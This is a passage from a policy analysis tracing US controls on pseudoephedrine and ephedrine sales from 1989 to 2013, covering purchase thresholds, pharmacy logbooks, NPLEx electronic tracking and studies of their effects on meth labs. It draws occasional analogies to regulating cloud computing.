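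The cost argument was sound for 2002, but it depended on most diversion happening before products reached shops. DEA warned that this would change, because producers would put more pressure on retail sources as controls on wholesalers improved. The number of shops was a major reason federal registration and record-keeping rules did not extend to retail sales. Cloud computing has far fewer sellers, so a government that wanted records on small customers would face a smaller obstacle.

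Many retailers thought the blister-pack exemption let them sell any quantity to anyone. DEA corrected them in its 2004 rule. The exemption covered sales by a "retail distributor", which the Act defined as a business that sold almost exclusively below-threshold amounts for personal use. A shop could make an occasional larger sale, for example to a family who were all ill or to someone who had driven a long way, but it had to register if it did so regularly.

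DEA's reading fits the statutory definition, but it came more than six years after the exemption took effect. "Almost exclusively" is also a vague standard for a shop assistant to apply.

### The 2000 Act

The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 lowered the retail and mail-order threshold from 24 grams to 9 grams, effective October 17, 2001. DEA's implementing rule in the Federal Register (2003) translates this into 184 tablets of 60 milligrams, or 367 of 30 milligrams. A single package of more than 3 grams also triggered the rules. Customers could still buy the medicine above either limit, but the shop had to register, check identification and keep a record.

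Congress again left blister packs sold in shops exempt, as DEA confirmed in the Federal Register's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). Mail-order firms, however, had to apply the 9-gram threshold to every kind of packaging. The Act fixed the problem with prescriptions by removing them from the monthly reports, along with free samples and deliveries to nursing homes.

The direct effect on shops was probably small. DEA noted that many had already voluntarily limited sales to 9 grams or less. A customer could also buy 183 tablets without giving a name, about six weeks' supply at the maximum dose and far more than the usual packet of 10 to 60. The more lasting change was that Congress was now willing to regulate a purchase as small as 9 grams, which a large family might conceivably make. That amount later became the most that one person may buy in 30 days.

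The table gives the thresholds for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from 1989 to the 2000 Act. The conversions assume 25-milligram ephedrine tablets and 60-milligram pseudoephedrine tablets.

| In force | Product covered | Threshold | In tablets | Still exempt | Where producers turned next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ephedrine powder | 1 kg | 48,800 | All medicines | Ephedrine tablets |
| 1989 | Pseudoephedrine powder | 1 kg | 20,000 | All medicines | Ephedrine tablets |
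| April 1994 | Ephedrine-only tablets | 1 kg | 48,800 | Combination ephedrine; pseudoephedrine medicines | Small purchases from many shops |
| November 1994 | Ephedrine-only tablets | None | 1 | Combination ephedrine; pseudoephedrine medicines | Both exempt groups |
| Never (1996 rule) | Most solid pseudoephedrine medicines | 48 g | 976 | Liquids, soft capsules, tablets with painkillers | Does not apply |
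| October 1996 | Combination ephedrine, retail and mail order | 24 g | 1,170 | Pseudoephedrine medicines, for one more year | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| October 1996 | Combination ephedrine, wholesale | 1 kg | 48,800 | Pseudoephedrine medicines, for one more year | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| October 1997 | Pseudoephedrine medicines, retail and mail order | 24 g | 488 | Blister packs and small liquids in shops | Corrupt wholesalers; blister packs |
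| October 1997 | Pseudoephedrine medicines, wholesale | 1 kg | 20,000 | No packaging exemption | Corrupt wholesalers |
| October 2001 | Pseudoephedrine medicines, retail and mail order | 9 g | 184 | Blister packs and small liquids in shops | Blister packs from several shops |

The threshold for pseudoephedrine fell by a factor of about 110, but the packaging exemption mattered more. A producer who could buy blister packs was not constrained by the limit on bottles, whether it was 488 tablets or 184.

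### What the rules achieved

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu tested the federal rules of 1989 to 1997 in two studies that checked whether monthly data shifted when each rule took effect. The first, *Impacts of Federal Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Regulations on Methamphetamine-Related Hospital Admissions* (2003), used records from western states. Admissions fell after the rules on bulk powder in 1989, ephedrine-only products in 1995 and pseudoephedrine products in 1997. The 1996 rule on combination ephedrine had little or no effect. Cunningham and Liu attributed the difference to lab size, because large labs depended on the other three products while combination ephedrine went mainly to small labs. Their second study, published in 2005, found a similar pattern in methamphetamine arrests in California.

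Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the fall in 1995 to the shutdown of large suppliers in the middle of the year, whereas Cunningham and Liu link it to the registration rules of August. The two events were so close together that their effects are hard to separate in monthly data. Even if the rules caused the fall, it did not last.

The same doubt applies to the fall after October 1997. Pseudoephedrine wholesalers became subject to the registration rules that month, and DEA began to prosecute them. Shops could still sell blister packs without records, so the pressure on wholesalers is a more likely cause of the reduced supply than the 24-gram retail threshold.

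The 1996 rule on combination ephedrine came closest in these years to testing a retail limit, because it applied to every form of packaging. It appears to have failed, which counts against such limits. But the test was unfair because pseudoephedrine remained exempt for another year, so a producer who could no longer buy enough combination ephedrine could buy pseudoephedrine in the same shop.

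## 2004 to 2006: identity checks, purchase limits and logbooks at the pharmacy

### Small labs become a local problem

After the 2000 Act, shops could still sell cold medicine in blister packs without keeping records, and small labs depended on this medicine. The rule that later regulated these sales (DEA, 2006) reported more than 17,170 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004. Between January 2000 and June 2006, police found 44,380 labs that had reportedly used pseudoephedrine and 7,125 that had used ephedrine. The vast majority of these labs got the chemical from medicines.

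These labs were hard for the public to ignore. DEA's *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Questions & Answers* mentions labs in homes, cars, hotel rooms and storage units, and adds that police had found at least one in every state within five years. The agency's estimates of toxic waste range from five to ten pounds for each pound of the drug made. In a 2006 survey of 500 county law enforcement officials, 48 percent called methamphetamine their main drug problem, slightly more than the combined share who named cocaine, marijuana or heroin.

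By 2005, state and local governments were paying most of the cost of cleaning up labs. DEA's spending on cleanup had fallen from $4 million in fiscal year 1998 to $650,000, while state and local spending had risen from $1.4 million to $17 million. This money generally paid only for removing chemicals that someone could reuse. The property owner had to deal with polluted soil and water, and if the owner could not pay, either local government did or the pollution remained.

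This helps explain why the states acted before Congress. Most of the methamphetamine Americans used came from large organizations that a state legislature could do little about. But the legislature could regulate shops in its state, and the state's taxpayers would benefit if the small labs closed.

### Oklahoma's law and the states that followed

Oklahoma acted first, in April 2004. The state added most pseudoephedrine medicines to Schedule V, the least restricted class of controlled drugs (Feder, 2006, *The Legal Regulation of Sales of Over-the-Counter Cold and Allergy Medication*). Only pharmacies could sell them. Customers had to show photo identification and sign a log, and they could buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days without a prescription. Liquids and gel capsules were exempt.

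Police recorded 1,068 lab incidents in Oklahoma in 2003 and 217 in 2005, a fall of 80 percent. The DEA presents this as proof that retail controls work. The comparison probably overstates their effect, because labs were already declining nationwide from early 2004, before most states had retail controls.

In the first year of Oklahoma's restrictions, sales of pseudoephedrine tablets fell by 35.5 percent, while sales of the exempt gel capsules more than doubled. Total pseudoephedrine sales fell by 16.2 percent, and sales of medicines with substitute decongestants rose by 24 percent. Overall cold and allergy sales fell by only 3.9 percent, so most people who gave up pseudoephedrine seem to have bought something else. Nobody knew how much of the lost pseudoephedrine sales had been supplying labs.

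Other states quickly followed, though counts vary. *From Policy to Practice* (O'Connor, Chriqui and colleagues, 2007) found that just over half the states had precursor laws in force by October 1, 2005. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) counted 35 states that restricted retail sales between 2004 and 2006, while Feder gives a figure of at least 39. The counts probably differ because they cover different laws and dates.

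The laws also varied. By DEA's count in September 2006, 27 states required photo identification, 26 required a signed log and 27 limited how much a customer could buy at once, but only 19 limited purchases by the week or month. Eight states, including Oklahoma, had put the medicines in Schedule V. Oregon's 2005 law was the strictest, requiring a prescription.

Newspapers reported in spring 2005 that CVS, Walgreens, Walmart, Target and several other chains planned to restrict sales nationwide by about August, without waiting for every state to legislate. Feder attributes these voluntary policies to worries about theft and the inconvenience of following different rules in different states. A chain that had already moved its stock behind the counter in Oklahoma had less reason to oppose a federal law that made its competitors do the same.

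The medicine makers also had less to lose from restrictions than in 1987 or 1996. They had begun to replace pseudoephedrine with decongestants that illicit producers could not turn into methamphetamine, and sold the new versions under the same brand names in boxes that looked the same. One major manufacturer expected to have converted half its decongestant line by January 2006. DEA found no maker of the restricted medicines that did not also sell substitutes.

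Companies made this change partly because of the new state laws on retail sales, but once they had made it, a national law threatened them much less. The effect on patients was less certain. When the federal rules came into force, DEA was still asking the public for studies on what dose of the substitutes would work.

### The 2005 Act

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 became law on March 9, 2006. Congress passed it as Title VII of the USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act, which mainly renewed counter-terrorism powers dating from 2001. Members voted on the whole package, so the final vote is weak evidence of what they thought of pharmacy logbooks.

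States with 49 percent of the US population already required logs, so the Act changed less than its status as a federal law suggests. It set a national minimum that replaced weaker state rules and left stricter ones in force.

Federal law had previously required shops to register and keep records only if they sold more than a threshold amount. DEA observes that this had worked as a limit on sales, since most shops would not sell more than the threshold if it meant paperwork. Only two retailers in the country had registered. A reporting threshold for cloud computing could have the same effect if providers turned away customers just above it.

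The Act replaced this system with duties that apply to ordinary purchases. DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) gives the date on which each began:

| Rule | Who must follow it | Start date in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell one customer at most 3.6 grams a day | All retail sellers | April 8 |
| Sell one customer at most 7.5 grams in 30 days | Mail-order firms | April 8 |
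| Buy at most 9 grams in 30 days | Customers | April 8 |
| Sell tablets and capsules only in blister packs | All retail sellers | April 8 |
| Confirm the customer's identity before posting | Mail-order firms | April 8 |
| Sell one customer at most 7.5 grams in 30 days | Temporary stands, such as kiosks | September 30 |
| Keep stock behind the counter or in a locked cabinet | Shops and stands | September 30 |
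| Check photo identification and keep a logbook | Shops and stands | September 30 |
| Train staff and certify compliance to DEA | Shops and stands | September 30 |

As well as controlling retail sales, the Act increased control of bulk supply by letting the Attorney General set annual production quotas for the chemicals and by tightening the rules on imports.

### The purchase limits

The daily limit covers everything a customer buys in a calendar day, across all transactions. But DEA did not require a shop to check whether the customer had already bought some that day, at the same counter or at another branch of the chain. The Act's civil penalty for exceeding the limit applies only if the seller knew, "independent of consulting the logbook", that the sale was illegal. A shop that had logged a customer's purchase in the morning would therefore not face this penalty for failing to check its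 logbook before selling to the same customer in the afternoon.

An ordinary shop has no 30-day limit to enforce. The limit of 9 grams in 30 days applies to the customer, who may import no more than 7.5 of those grams by post or private carrier. Mail-order firms and temporary stands, however, must limit what they sell each customer over 30 days. DEA interprets this period as the 30 days before each sale, so a customer's allowance does not reset on the first of the month.

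Strangely, the shops had the records needed to add up a person's purchases but mostly had no duty to do so. Customers had to keep their own count or face criminal penalties, and nobody had to give them a running total.

It also made the limit hard to enforce without a lot of clerical work by police. The first arrest for exceeding the federal limit was in western New York, where investigators had compiled a database of their county's sales by hand, according to The Tan Sheet's *First Arrest Under Combat Meth Act Generated By Local Database In NY*.

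### The counter, the identity check and the logbook

Sellers must keep the medicine out of customers' reach until staff hand it over. Stores other than pharmacies can also sell it. A gas station, for example, can keep it behind the till or in a locked cabinet. DEA compared these cabinets to the ones stores use for cigarettes and expected them to cost $200 to $600.

The Food and Drug Administration might not have been able to create this arrangement. The law it enforces appears to recognize only two classes of medicine, prescription and over-the-counter, and Feder thought it unclear whether the agency could add a third for medicines kept behind the counter. DEA had long used its power over chemicals to require shops to keep ephedrine-only products behind the counter, and Congress extended that approach to cold medicine through a law about drug-making.

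A customer must show a photo identity card issued by a state or the federal government, or another document on a list that Congress took from immigration regulations and that DEA had no power to change. The list is broad enough to include school identity cards and voter registration cards, and people under 18 who have none of these documents can use a report card or a nursery-school record.

Shop staff must compare the name in the log with the name on the customer's identity document, but they don't have to check the address. Mail-order firms must check both. A customer in a shop could therefore give an old or invented address with little risk that anyone would notice at the time.

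The customer enters a name, an address, and the date and time, and signs. The seller adds the product's name and quantity. The seller must display a warning that lying in the log can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, and must keep each entry for at least two years. The log can be electronic, but a paper log must be a bound book, like those pharmacies already used for some controlled drugs.

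Shops keep the log on the premises or at the company's central office and don't send copies to DEA. Mail-order firms, by contrast, have had to report every sale to the agency each month since 1996. The Act therefore produced a huge amount of information about buyers but left it scattered among tens of thousands of shops, many of which kept it on paper.

The one exemption from the log and the identity check is for a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, which is one ordinary tablet or two half-strength ones. The exemption mainly helps convenience stores. DEA estimated that a small store sold only $20 to $40 of these medicines a month to lawful customers, and that it could comply for about $50 by stocking only the exempt packages.

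Everyone else would have to spend time on each purchase. DEA guessed that Americans bought these medicines about 133 million times a year, or nearly 8,000 purchases for every lab incident in 2004. It expected each log entry to take one to two minutes. In states that did not already have logs, customers and staff would spend about 4.5 million hours a year on the new requirements. DEA put the annual cost of that time at $73 million to $93 million. These figures are rough, since estimates of the market's size ranged from $500 million to $1.5 billion, but they suggest that small delays for each person would add up to a large total burden.

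### What sellers must certify

Employees who hand over the medicine or take payment for it must first complete training based on DEA's material and sign a statement saying they have done so. The seller then certifies to DEA that it has trained its staff, understands the rules and will follow them. Each location needs its own certificate, which the seller must renew every year.

Self-certification avoided the high cost that had led DEA to exempt shops from registration. The agency built a website that issued certificates automatically, and it proposed a $32 fee. It also expected many small shops to stop selling the medicine, and planned for only about 89,000 sellers.

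Regulating shops took less work because DEA gave up the background check. A wholesaler applying to register had to satisfy DEA that it could be trusted, whereas a shop only had to promise to obey the rules, though a knowingly false promise was a crime. The number of sellers had been a strong argument against applying wholesale rules to shops, but it did little to prevent this simpler kind of control.

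### Penalties, police access and privacy

Sellers who exceed the sales limits face civil and possibly criminal penalties. If a shop knowingly or recklessly breaks the rules, DEA can also ban it from selling the medicine. The agency must normally give at least 30 days' notice and a chance for a hearing, and the shop can keep selling until the final decision. If DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can stop the sales immediately.

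A customer who "knowingly or intentionally" buys more than 9 grams in 30 days commits a crime. Prosecutors do not have to show that the customer planned to make methamphetamine or to pass the tablets to someone who would. This makes the law much easier to enforce against people who buy for drug producers, but also much harsher on people who buy only for their family.

Shops may show the logs to the DEA and to state and local police. The privacy rule does not require the police to suspect a particular customer first. A shop that hands over its log in good faith is immune from civil lawsuits unless it acted with gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, so it has little legal reason to refuse a request.

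The main protection for customers is a limit on how the logbook information can be used. According to the DEA, nobody may access, use or share it except to comply with the Controlled Substances Act or to help with a product recall. This should prevent shops from using the log for marketing and employers from learning who takes what. But the Act covers every illegal drug, so the wording seems to allow police to use the logs in investigations unrelated to methamphetamine.

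### How much medicine is 9 grams?

The limits apply only to the weight of the base, which makes up about 82 percent of pseudoephedrine hydrochloride, the usual salt. A tablet labelled 30 milligrams therefore counts as about 24.6 milligrams. Nine grams is about 366 tablets, the figure in DEA's table, and the daily limit of 3.6 grams is 146 tablets.

DEA set its earlier thresholds using a maximum dose of about eight 30-milligram tablets a day. An adult taking that dose every day would use 240 tablets in 30 days, about two thirds of the allowance, so even someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to reach the limit through their own use.

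The limit is too low, however, for a parent who buys for two people taking the maximum dose. They would need 480 tablets, 114 more than the limit, and would run out on the 23rd day. The two could avoid this by each buying their own, unless one is housebound or is a child whom state law prevents from buying.

In Illinois, Tim Naveau exceeded a monthly limit of 7.5 grams by buying allergy medicine for himself and his teenage son, according to a local news report quoted in Reason's *Man Arrested for Allergies*. He took a 24-hour Claritin-D tablet almost every day, which put him just under the limit, and then bought some for his son, who was going to church camp and was too young to buy it himself. Two months later there was a warrant for Naveau's arrest, and he spent hours in the county jail. PoliBlog, quoting the same report, adds that he had used several pharmacies and that the charge was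 a Class B misdemeanor.

The 7.5-gram limit and the ban on sales to minors suggest that this was a state prosecution. It still illustrates the federal problem, because the federal limit is only slightly higher and also applies to the buyer. Naveau's case also shows how confusing the weights can be. Thirty 240-milligram tablets contain 7.2 grams by the label, which the news report described as just under his limit. By DEA's table, they contain only about 5.6 grams of base, so he could have bought ten more.

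The head of the local drug enforcement unit defended the arrests, saying the number of labs had fallen sharply. Reason magazine objected that criminal intent no longer mattered. Both points can be true, because a rule that ignores the buyer's reasons is easier to apply and will sometimes catch people like Naveau, though one arrest doesn't show how often this happened.

### The effect on labs and on the drug supply

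The best evidence on the retail laws comes from Dobkin and colleagues. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could check whether lab seizures fell more in states that had just adopted one than in states that had not yet done so. They used monthly seizure data for every state from January 2002 to March 2008, and recorded when each state's first purchase limit, identity check, logbook or storage rule took effect.

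The number of labs was falling everywhere, so a simple comparison of 2003 with 2007 would attribute the whole decline to the laws. Dobkin and colleagues compared states in the same month, which removed changes that affected the whole country, and allowed each state to have its own trend. The states that adopted a law showed no unusual change in the year before it took effect, which makes the comparison more credible.

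The laws reduced the number of labs that police discovered by 36 percent, or about five per state each month, from an average of 13.9. Labs that could make less than 2 ounces at a time fell by 32 percent, and those that could make 2 to 8 ounces fell by 54 percent. Larger labs fell by 22 percent, but that result was not statistically significant. Weighting labs by their size, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that domestic production capacity fell by about a quarter. Without the result for larger labs, the estimate is 17 percent.

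Police find only some labs, so a change in the share they find could distort these figures. Some departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly in the logs, which probably raised that share. If so, the number of labs fell by more than the figures show. For example, if the number of labs halved while the chance of finding each one rose by a tenth, discoveries would fall by only 45 percent.

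The drug market barely changed. The estimated change in the price of a gram ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the model, against an average price of $49. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Dobkin and colleagues also found no change in arrests for possessing or selling the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine.

The study measured consumption in two ways, using drug tests of employees and hospital records of patients who had used amphetamines. Neither showed a significant change. The workplace figures are precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10 percent in the share of tests that were positive. But a test only detects whether someone has used the drug in the past few days. Someone who used half as much would still usually test positive, so the study is much better at detecting a fall in the number of users than a fall in how much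 each one took.

Outside supply is the most likely explanation. If small local labs made only a minority of the methamphetamine in a state, and other producers could quickly replace it, closing the labs would have little effect on users. The journal version, *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014), adds that producers seem to have bought medicine in neighboring states without such laws but did not systematically move their labs there. It infers that production shifted abroad.

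The retail laws made fires, contamination and injuries from small labs less common, which was the benefit that state governments had most wanted. They apparently did very little to reduce methamphetamine use, although they imposed identity checks on millions of lawful customers. The supply disruption of 1995 caused a large fall in drug use and had little direct effect on ordinary buyers, but it lasted only months.

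### Did crime fall?

D'Este (2015), in *Drugs and Crime in the US*, reaches a more favorable conclusion. He compared counties in states that restricted sales in 2005 with counties in states that had no such law, using data from 2001 to 2006, and found that the restrictions reduced property and violent crime by 8 to 16 percent. He also estimated that they reduced the number of labs by 37 percent. That is almost identical to the estimate by Dobkin and colleagues, but it is only modest confirmation because both studies used federal seizure records.

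D'Este's explanation is that many small producers were heavy users who made the drug for themselves, their relatives and their friends. When they lost access to the medicine they made it from, he argues, they could not easily find a dealer, and the most extreme use declined. He points out that the price of a pure gram rose briefly by 55 to 108 percent in the quarter when most of the states introduced their restrictions. He also found that arrests for selling the relevant class of drugs fell by 23 percent.

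If this is right, a small group of very heavy users could have committed less crime while average consumption stayed the same. Workplace drug tests would miss such a change, since few of these users would have had jobs that required testing. Hospital records should have been more likely to reflect it, but they showed no significant change.

There are other reasons to treat the fall in crime as only a possibility, although the fall in labs is well established. D'Este's paper was a draft marked preliminary and incomplete. The states that restricted sales did so because they had serious methamphetamine problems, while crack cocaine and heroin were the bigger problems in the comparison states, so crime might have moved differently in the two groups even without the laws. His price data are national, so they can't show whether prices rose more where the laws applied. It is also hard to see why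 closing small labs would reduce crime so much when the far larger disruption of 1995 had no clear effect on crime in California.

### Which rules mattered

States usually adopted several rules at once, so it is hard to know which ones closed the labs. McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2011), in *State Methamphetamine Precursor Policies and Changes in Small Toxic Lab Methamphetamine Production*, tried to separate the rules' effects by comparing the details of each state's law with its seizures of small labs from 2004 to 2006. Seizures fell most in states that combined purchase limits, a check by the sales clerk and a named agency to monitor shops and track repeat purchases. Making it a crime to break the purchase rules was not associated with any reduction.

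Dobkin and colleagues criticize this study for covering only three years and only the states that had acted by October 2005. They also think it does too little to control for nationwide changes. These are good reasons to doubt the exact results. Another is that states with the most comprehensive laws may also have policed labs more vigorously.

Still, the finding about criminal penalties raises doubts about the federal Act, which made it a crime to buy more than the limit but did not require ordinary shops to track a customer's purchases across stores.

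## 2006 to 2013: electronic tracking and pooled buying

### Why separate logbooks could not enforce a limit

The 2005 Act limited each customer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine in 30 days, but every shop kept its own log. In Kentucky, which already had its own 9-gram limit, Christopher Pitcock bought medicine containing 5.76 grams at a Walgreens on March 19, 2006, and another 4.80 grams at a different pharmacy the next day. The second purchase put him over the limit, but staff at the second pharmacy could not have learned this from their own log. Detectives found the two entries when they searched the pharmacies' records. Pitcock pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *Pitcock v. Commonwealth* (2009).

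Police rarely had time to review paper logs by hand. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ephedrine* (2011), an analysis of a bill on electronic logs, mentions a shortage of staff for this work. Lab incidents in California rose to 346 in 2008, and many agencies, including the DEA, attributed the rise to "smurfing".

People used that word for two practices. In one, a single person visited several shops and went over the limit, as Pitcock did. In the other, pooled buying, a producer recruited many people who each bought a legal amount. Linked logs would expose a person who went over the limit, but pooled buyers who all stayed under it would look like ordinary customers.

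### The 2008 Act and the state laws

In 2007, Senator Dick Durbin and 14 other senators, including Barack Obama and Joe Biden, proposed federal grants for electronic logbook systems in the *Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2007*. A Senate committee replaced the whole text in September 2008. The version that became law that October, the *Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008*, contained no grants.

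Most of the Act was about signatures. Customers could sign an electronic pad, a paper book next to a printed sticker, or a printout that the shop kept in a binder. Shops could record the other details with a bar-code reader. The Act did not change shops' duties to check identification and keep the records.

Much of this was already legal, because DEA's 2006 rules had allowed electronic signatures and bar-code readers. According to DEA's *Implementation of the Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008* (2011), the new law gave shops more flexibility at no extra cost. The only comment on the proposed rule came from an association of chain drug stores, which welcomed the chance to check customers' identification and record their details with the same scan.

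The requirements that shops keep electronic logs, link them and refuse sales came from the states, not the Act, and some states had started earlier. Oklahoma and Tennessee began electronic tracking in 2006. Kentucky had allowed electronic logs since 2005 and had statewide tracking by June 2008. According to GAO, 19 states had stop-sale systems in December 2012. Seventeen of them used NPLEx, and seven more states were about to join it.

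### How NPLEx handles a sale

When a customer asks for the medicine, the clerk scans or types in the customer's ID details, the product and the number of grams. A central database adds up what that person has bought in every state that uses NPLEx and checks whether the new purchase would break a daily or 30-day limit. Appriss, which runs the database, told the Oregon Legislature in 2021 that the result comes back in less than a second. By then, 36 states used the system by law.

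If the purchase would exceed a limit, the clerk sees an alert and must refuse the sale. The system can also block customers who are too young or who have a conviction for making methamphetamine. Clerks who reasonably fear immediate harm can override the alert, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Washington State Methamphetamine Precursor Electronic Tracking System*.

The refusals also protect lawful customers who lose count of their purchases. With a linked log, the pharmacy would probably have refused to sell the allergy medicine to Tim Naveau, the Illinois father whom police instead arrested on a warrant two months later.

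Police can search the records through a website by person, identity document or pharmacy, and see attempts and refusals as well as completed purchases. They can also put a watch on a named person. A drug task force in Tennessee watched someone it had already linked to methamphetamine, and got an e-mail when that person next bought pseudoephedrine. It later established that the buyer had sold the medicine to a producer in Mississippi.

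Other officers told GAO that they rarely began an investigation with the database. They found labs through informants, hotlines and traffic stops, then used the purchase records to build the case. An official in Iowa said the records helped investigators estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect had diverted and identify which shops' security video they needed.

### Why the medicine makers pay

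NPLEx began in November 2009, with Kentucky, Illinois and Louisiana as the first states, according to Pharmacy Times. Appriss, based in Louisville, had developed the technology in Kentucky. The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI), a nonprofit that trains police, administers the system and signs the agreements with states. Companies that make pseudoephedrine medicines fund the system through a fee based on their sales, and states, shops and police pay nothing.

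In the 1980s, medicine makers had fought a bill that would have made companies keep sales records. They were now paying for a database of their customers' names because many state legislators wanted a stricter rule requiring prescriptions. Their trade group, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, told California legislators that tracking was an alternative to prescription proposals, which it called an "extreme reaction". The manufacturers also promoted tracking to state legislatures through a campaign called Stop Meth Not Meds, according to The Missouri Times' *State anti-meth measure working, study says*. Tennessee legislators debated both options in 2011 and chose NPLEx over a prescription rule, according to the Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013).

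Whatever the companies' motive, tracking spared customers a visit to the doctor and gave police better records than paper logs did. But the companies stood to benefit if legislators believed it worked, whether or not it closed labs. The California Attorney General's office, which was sponsoring a rival prescription bill, argued that tracking had failed in other states and would only delay the stronger measure. California's sheriffs supported the tracking bill, while narcotics officers there opposed it. Narcotics officers in Kentucky, where Appriss had developed the technology, lobbied for a prescription law, according to The Tan Sheet's *Kentucky police push for Rx-only PSE*.

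Industry funding also limited the states' choices. The manufacturers had exclusive contracts with Appriss and NADDI and could not pay for a competing system, so a state that wanted the industry to pay for tracking had to accept NPLEx. California already had a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. The state hired the contractor for that database itself and could choose between bidders. Under the proposed NPLEx arrangement, it would have had an agreement with NADDI but no contract with the company holding the data.

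GAO warned that the manufacturers might not keep paying for the electronic log. In Kentucky, at least, they have a strong reason to continue, because state law forbids pharmacies to sell the medicine unless someone provides the log free of charge, according to the Kentucky Legislature. Pharmacies there would have to stop selling it if the manufacturers stopped paying and nobody else took over.

### More labs despite tracking

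Nationally, lab incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. Then they rose again, to more than 15,000 in 2010. The South and Midwest had most of the increase, while the West and Northeast stayed low. GAO looked separately at the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest:

| State | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
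| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 442 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 194 | 784 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 834 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |

By 2010, incidents in each of these states had more than tripled since 2007, while the national figure had roughly doubled. This is strong evidence that tracking alone does not bring labs down, but much weaker evidence that tracking made no difference, because nobody knows how many labs these states would have had without it. All three are in the part of the country where labs were increasing anyway.

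Tennessee's figures are also weak evidence about stop-sale systems, because the state's earlier system let sales above the limit go through and reported them to police, and legislators did not adopt NPLEx until 2011. Kentucky is a better test because NPLEx grew out of Kentucky's system. Incidents there almost quadrupled between 2008 and 2011.

The incident data have several weaknesses. An incident can be a working lab, a dump site, or a find of chemicals or glassware. Many tiny labs could also produce more incidents than a few larger ones while making less of the drug. Police had to report an incident only when DEA paid for the cleanup, and DEA had no cleanup money from February to September 2011, so the national total of 13,530 for that year is probably too low. Police also add records late, which may be why DEA's 2006 rule gave about 17,170 incidents for 2004, far fewer than the later count.

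### Smaller batches

Federal, state and local officials gave GAO two main reasons for the increase. The first was a new technique that began to spread in 2007 and let people make very small batches with less equipment and pseudoephedrine. Of the labs seized from 2008 to 2011 whose capacity police recorded, more than 87 percent had a capacity of less than 2 ounces per batch.

This weakened the purchase limit without any change in the law. Someone who made the drug only for personal use could need so little medicine that the legal allowance was enough, or nearly enough with help from a friend. Better algorithms can weaken a compute threshold in the same way.

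### Pooled buying and false identities

The other reason was pooled buying. A purchase limit applies to each buyer, but a producer can collect from as many buyers as will cooperate. If ten people each buy 9 grams in a month, the producer gets 90 grams and NPLEx approves every sale.

Some of the groups officials described were just a drug user's relatives and friends. Others were organized businesses that sold to brokers, who often supplied large labs in California run by Mexican trafficking organizations. The buyers included elderly people, homeless people and college students. A box of medicine that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, so the work paid well for someone with little money.

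False identities let one buyer appear in the tracking system as several. In 2012, after a routine traffic stop, police in Tennessee identified a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. They had bought more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine, and the system had blocked only one transaction, for 2.4 grams.

Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have bought 648 grams in the same nine months. If the figures for the ring are roughly complete, perfect identity checks would barely have reduced what its members could buy. Better identification can enforce a limit on each person without showing where the medicine goes afterwards.

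False names also made the records weaker evidence. According to a national advisory board of police and federal officials, prosecutors had begun to prefer having eyewitness accounts and surveillance before bringing charges or authorizing a search. This offset some of the labor that electronic logs had saved.

### What the refusals prove

The manufacturers and their supporters pointed to the number of sales that NPLEx stopped. In 2011, across 11 states, it blocked 435,406 purchases, about 2.7 percent of attempts, and allowed 15,479,147. The blocked purchases came to 1.14 million grams, compared with 31.1 million grams sold.

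Refusing a sale did not necessarily prevent methamphetamine from being made. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observed that nobody knew whether most of the refused customers were buying for producers or were allergy sufferers who had lost track of how much they had bought. A producer could also send someone else to buy the same box.

How much the refusals achieved depends on how much of the medicine sold in shops ended up in labs. The Tennessee Comptroller reports an estimate of 3 to 5 percent from the manufacturers' association and one of 30 to 70 percent from the state's methamphetamine task force. If every refused purchase in the 2011 figures was for a producer, and none of these buyers got the medicine another way, NPLEx stopped about half of attempted diversion on the manufacturers' estimate and about a tenth at most on the task force's. Both figures are too high, since some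 refused customers were certainly innocent.

The manufacturers' low estimate makes tracking look effective, but it also means that at least 95 percent of the medicine went to lawful users, who all had to enter their names in a police database. About one in ten adults in Tennessee bought the medicine in the first half of 2012.

### Refusing the sale or following the buyer

Before joining NPLEx, Indiana and Tennessee used lead-generating systems, which notified police of purchases above the limit but did not stop them. Exceeding the limit was an offense, so police could use the purchase records to make an arrest or request a search warrant. NPLEx stops the sale, so there is no completed offense to investigate. Officials in both states told GAO that investigations had become slower and needed more work.

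A ruling on an appeal in Iowa helps explain the complaint. Police had searched a man's home partly because he had bought pseudoephedrine, and the court threw out the evidence they found. It held that a legal purchase "standing alone" did not give police probable cause, according to Radio Iowa's *Court says buying pseudoephedrine not probable cause for drug search* (2010). When a system blocks every purchase it identifies as illegal, police need other evidence to search a suspected lab.

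But letting the sale go through has serious drawbacks. The producer gets the medicine, and the public benefits only if police follow up before it is made into methamphetamine. A customer who has simply miscounted their purchases becomes a suspect. Tennessee took this approach before it adopted NPLEx, and lab incidents there rose from 603 in 2007 to 2,153 in 2010. Stop-sale systems therefore seem better, especially because police can still watch named suspects and review refused attempts. Neither type of system can do much about buyers who stay under the limit.

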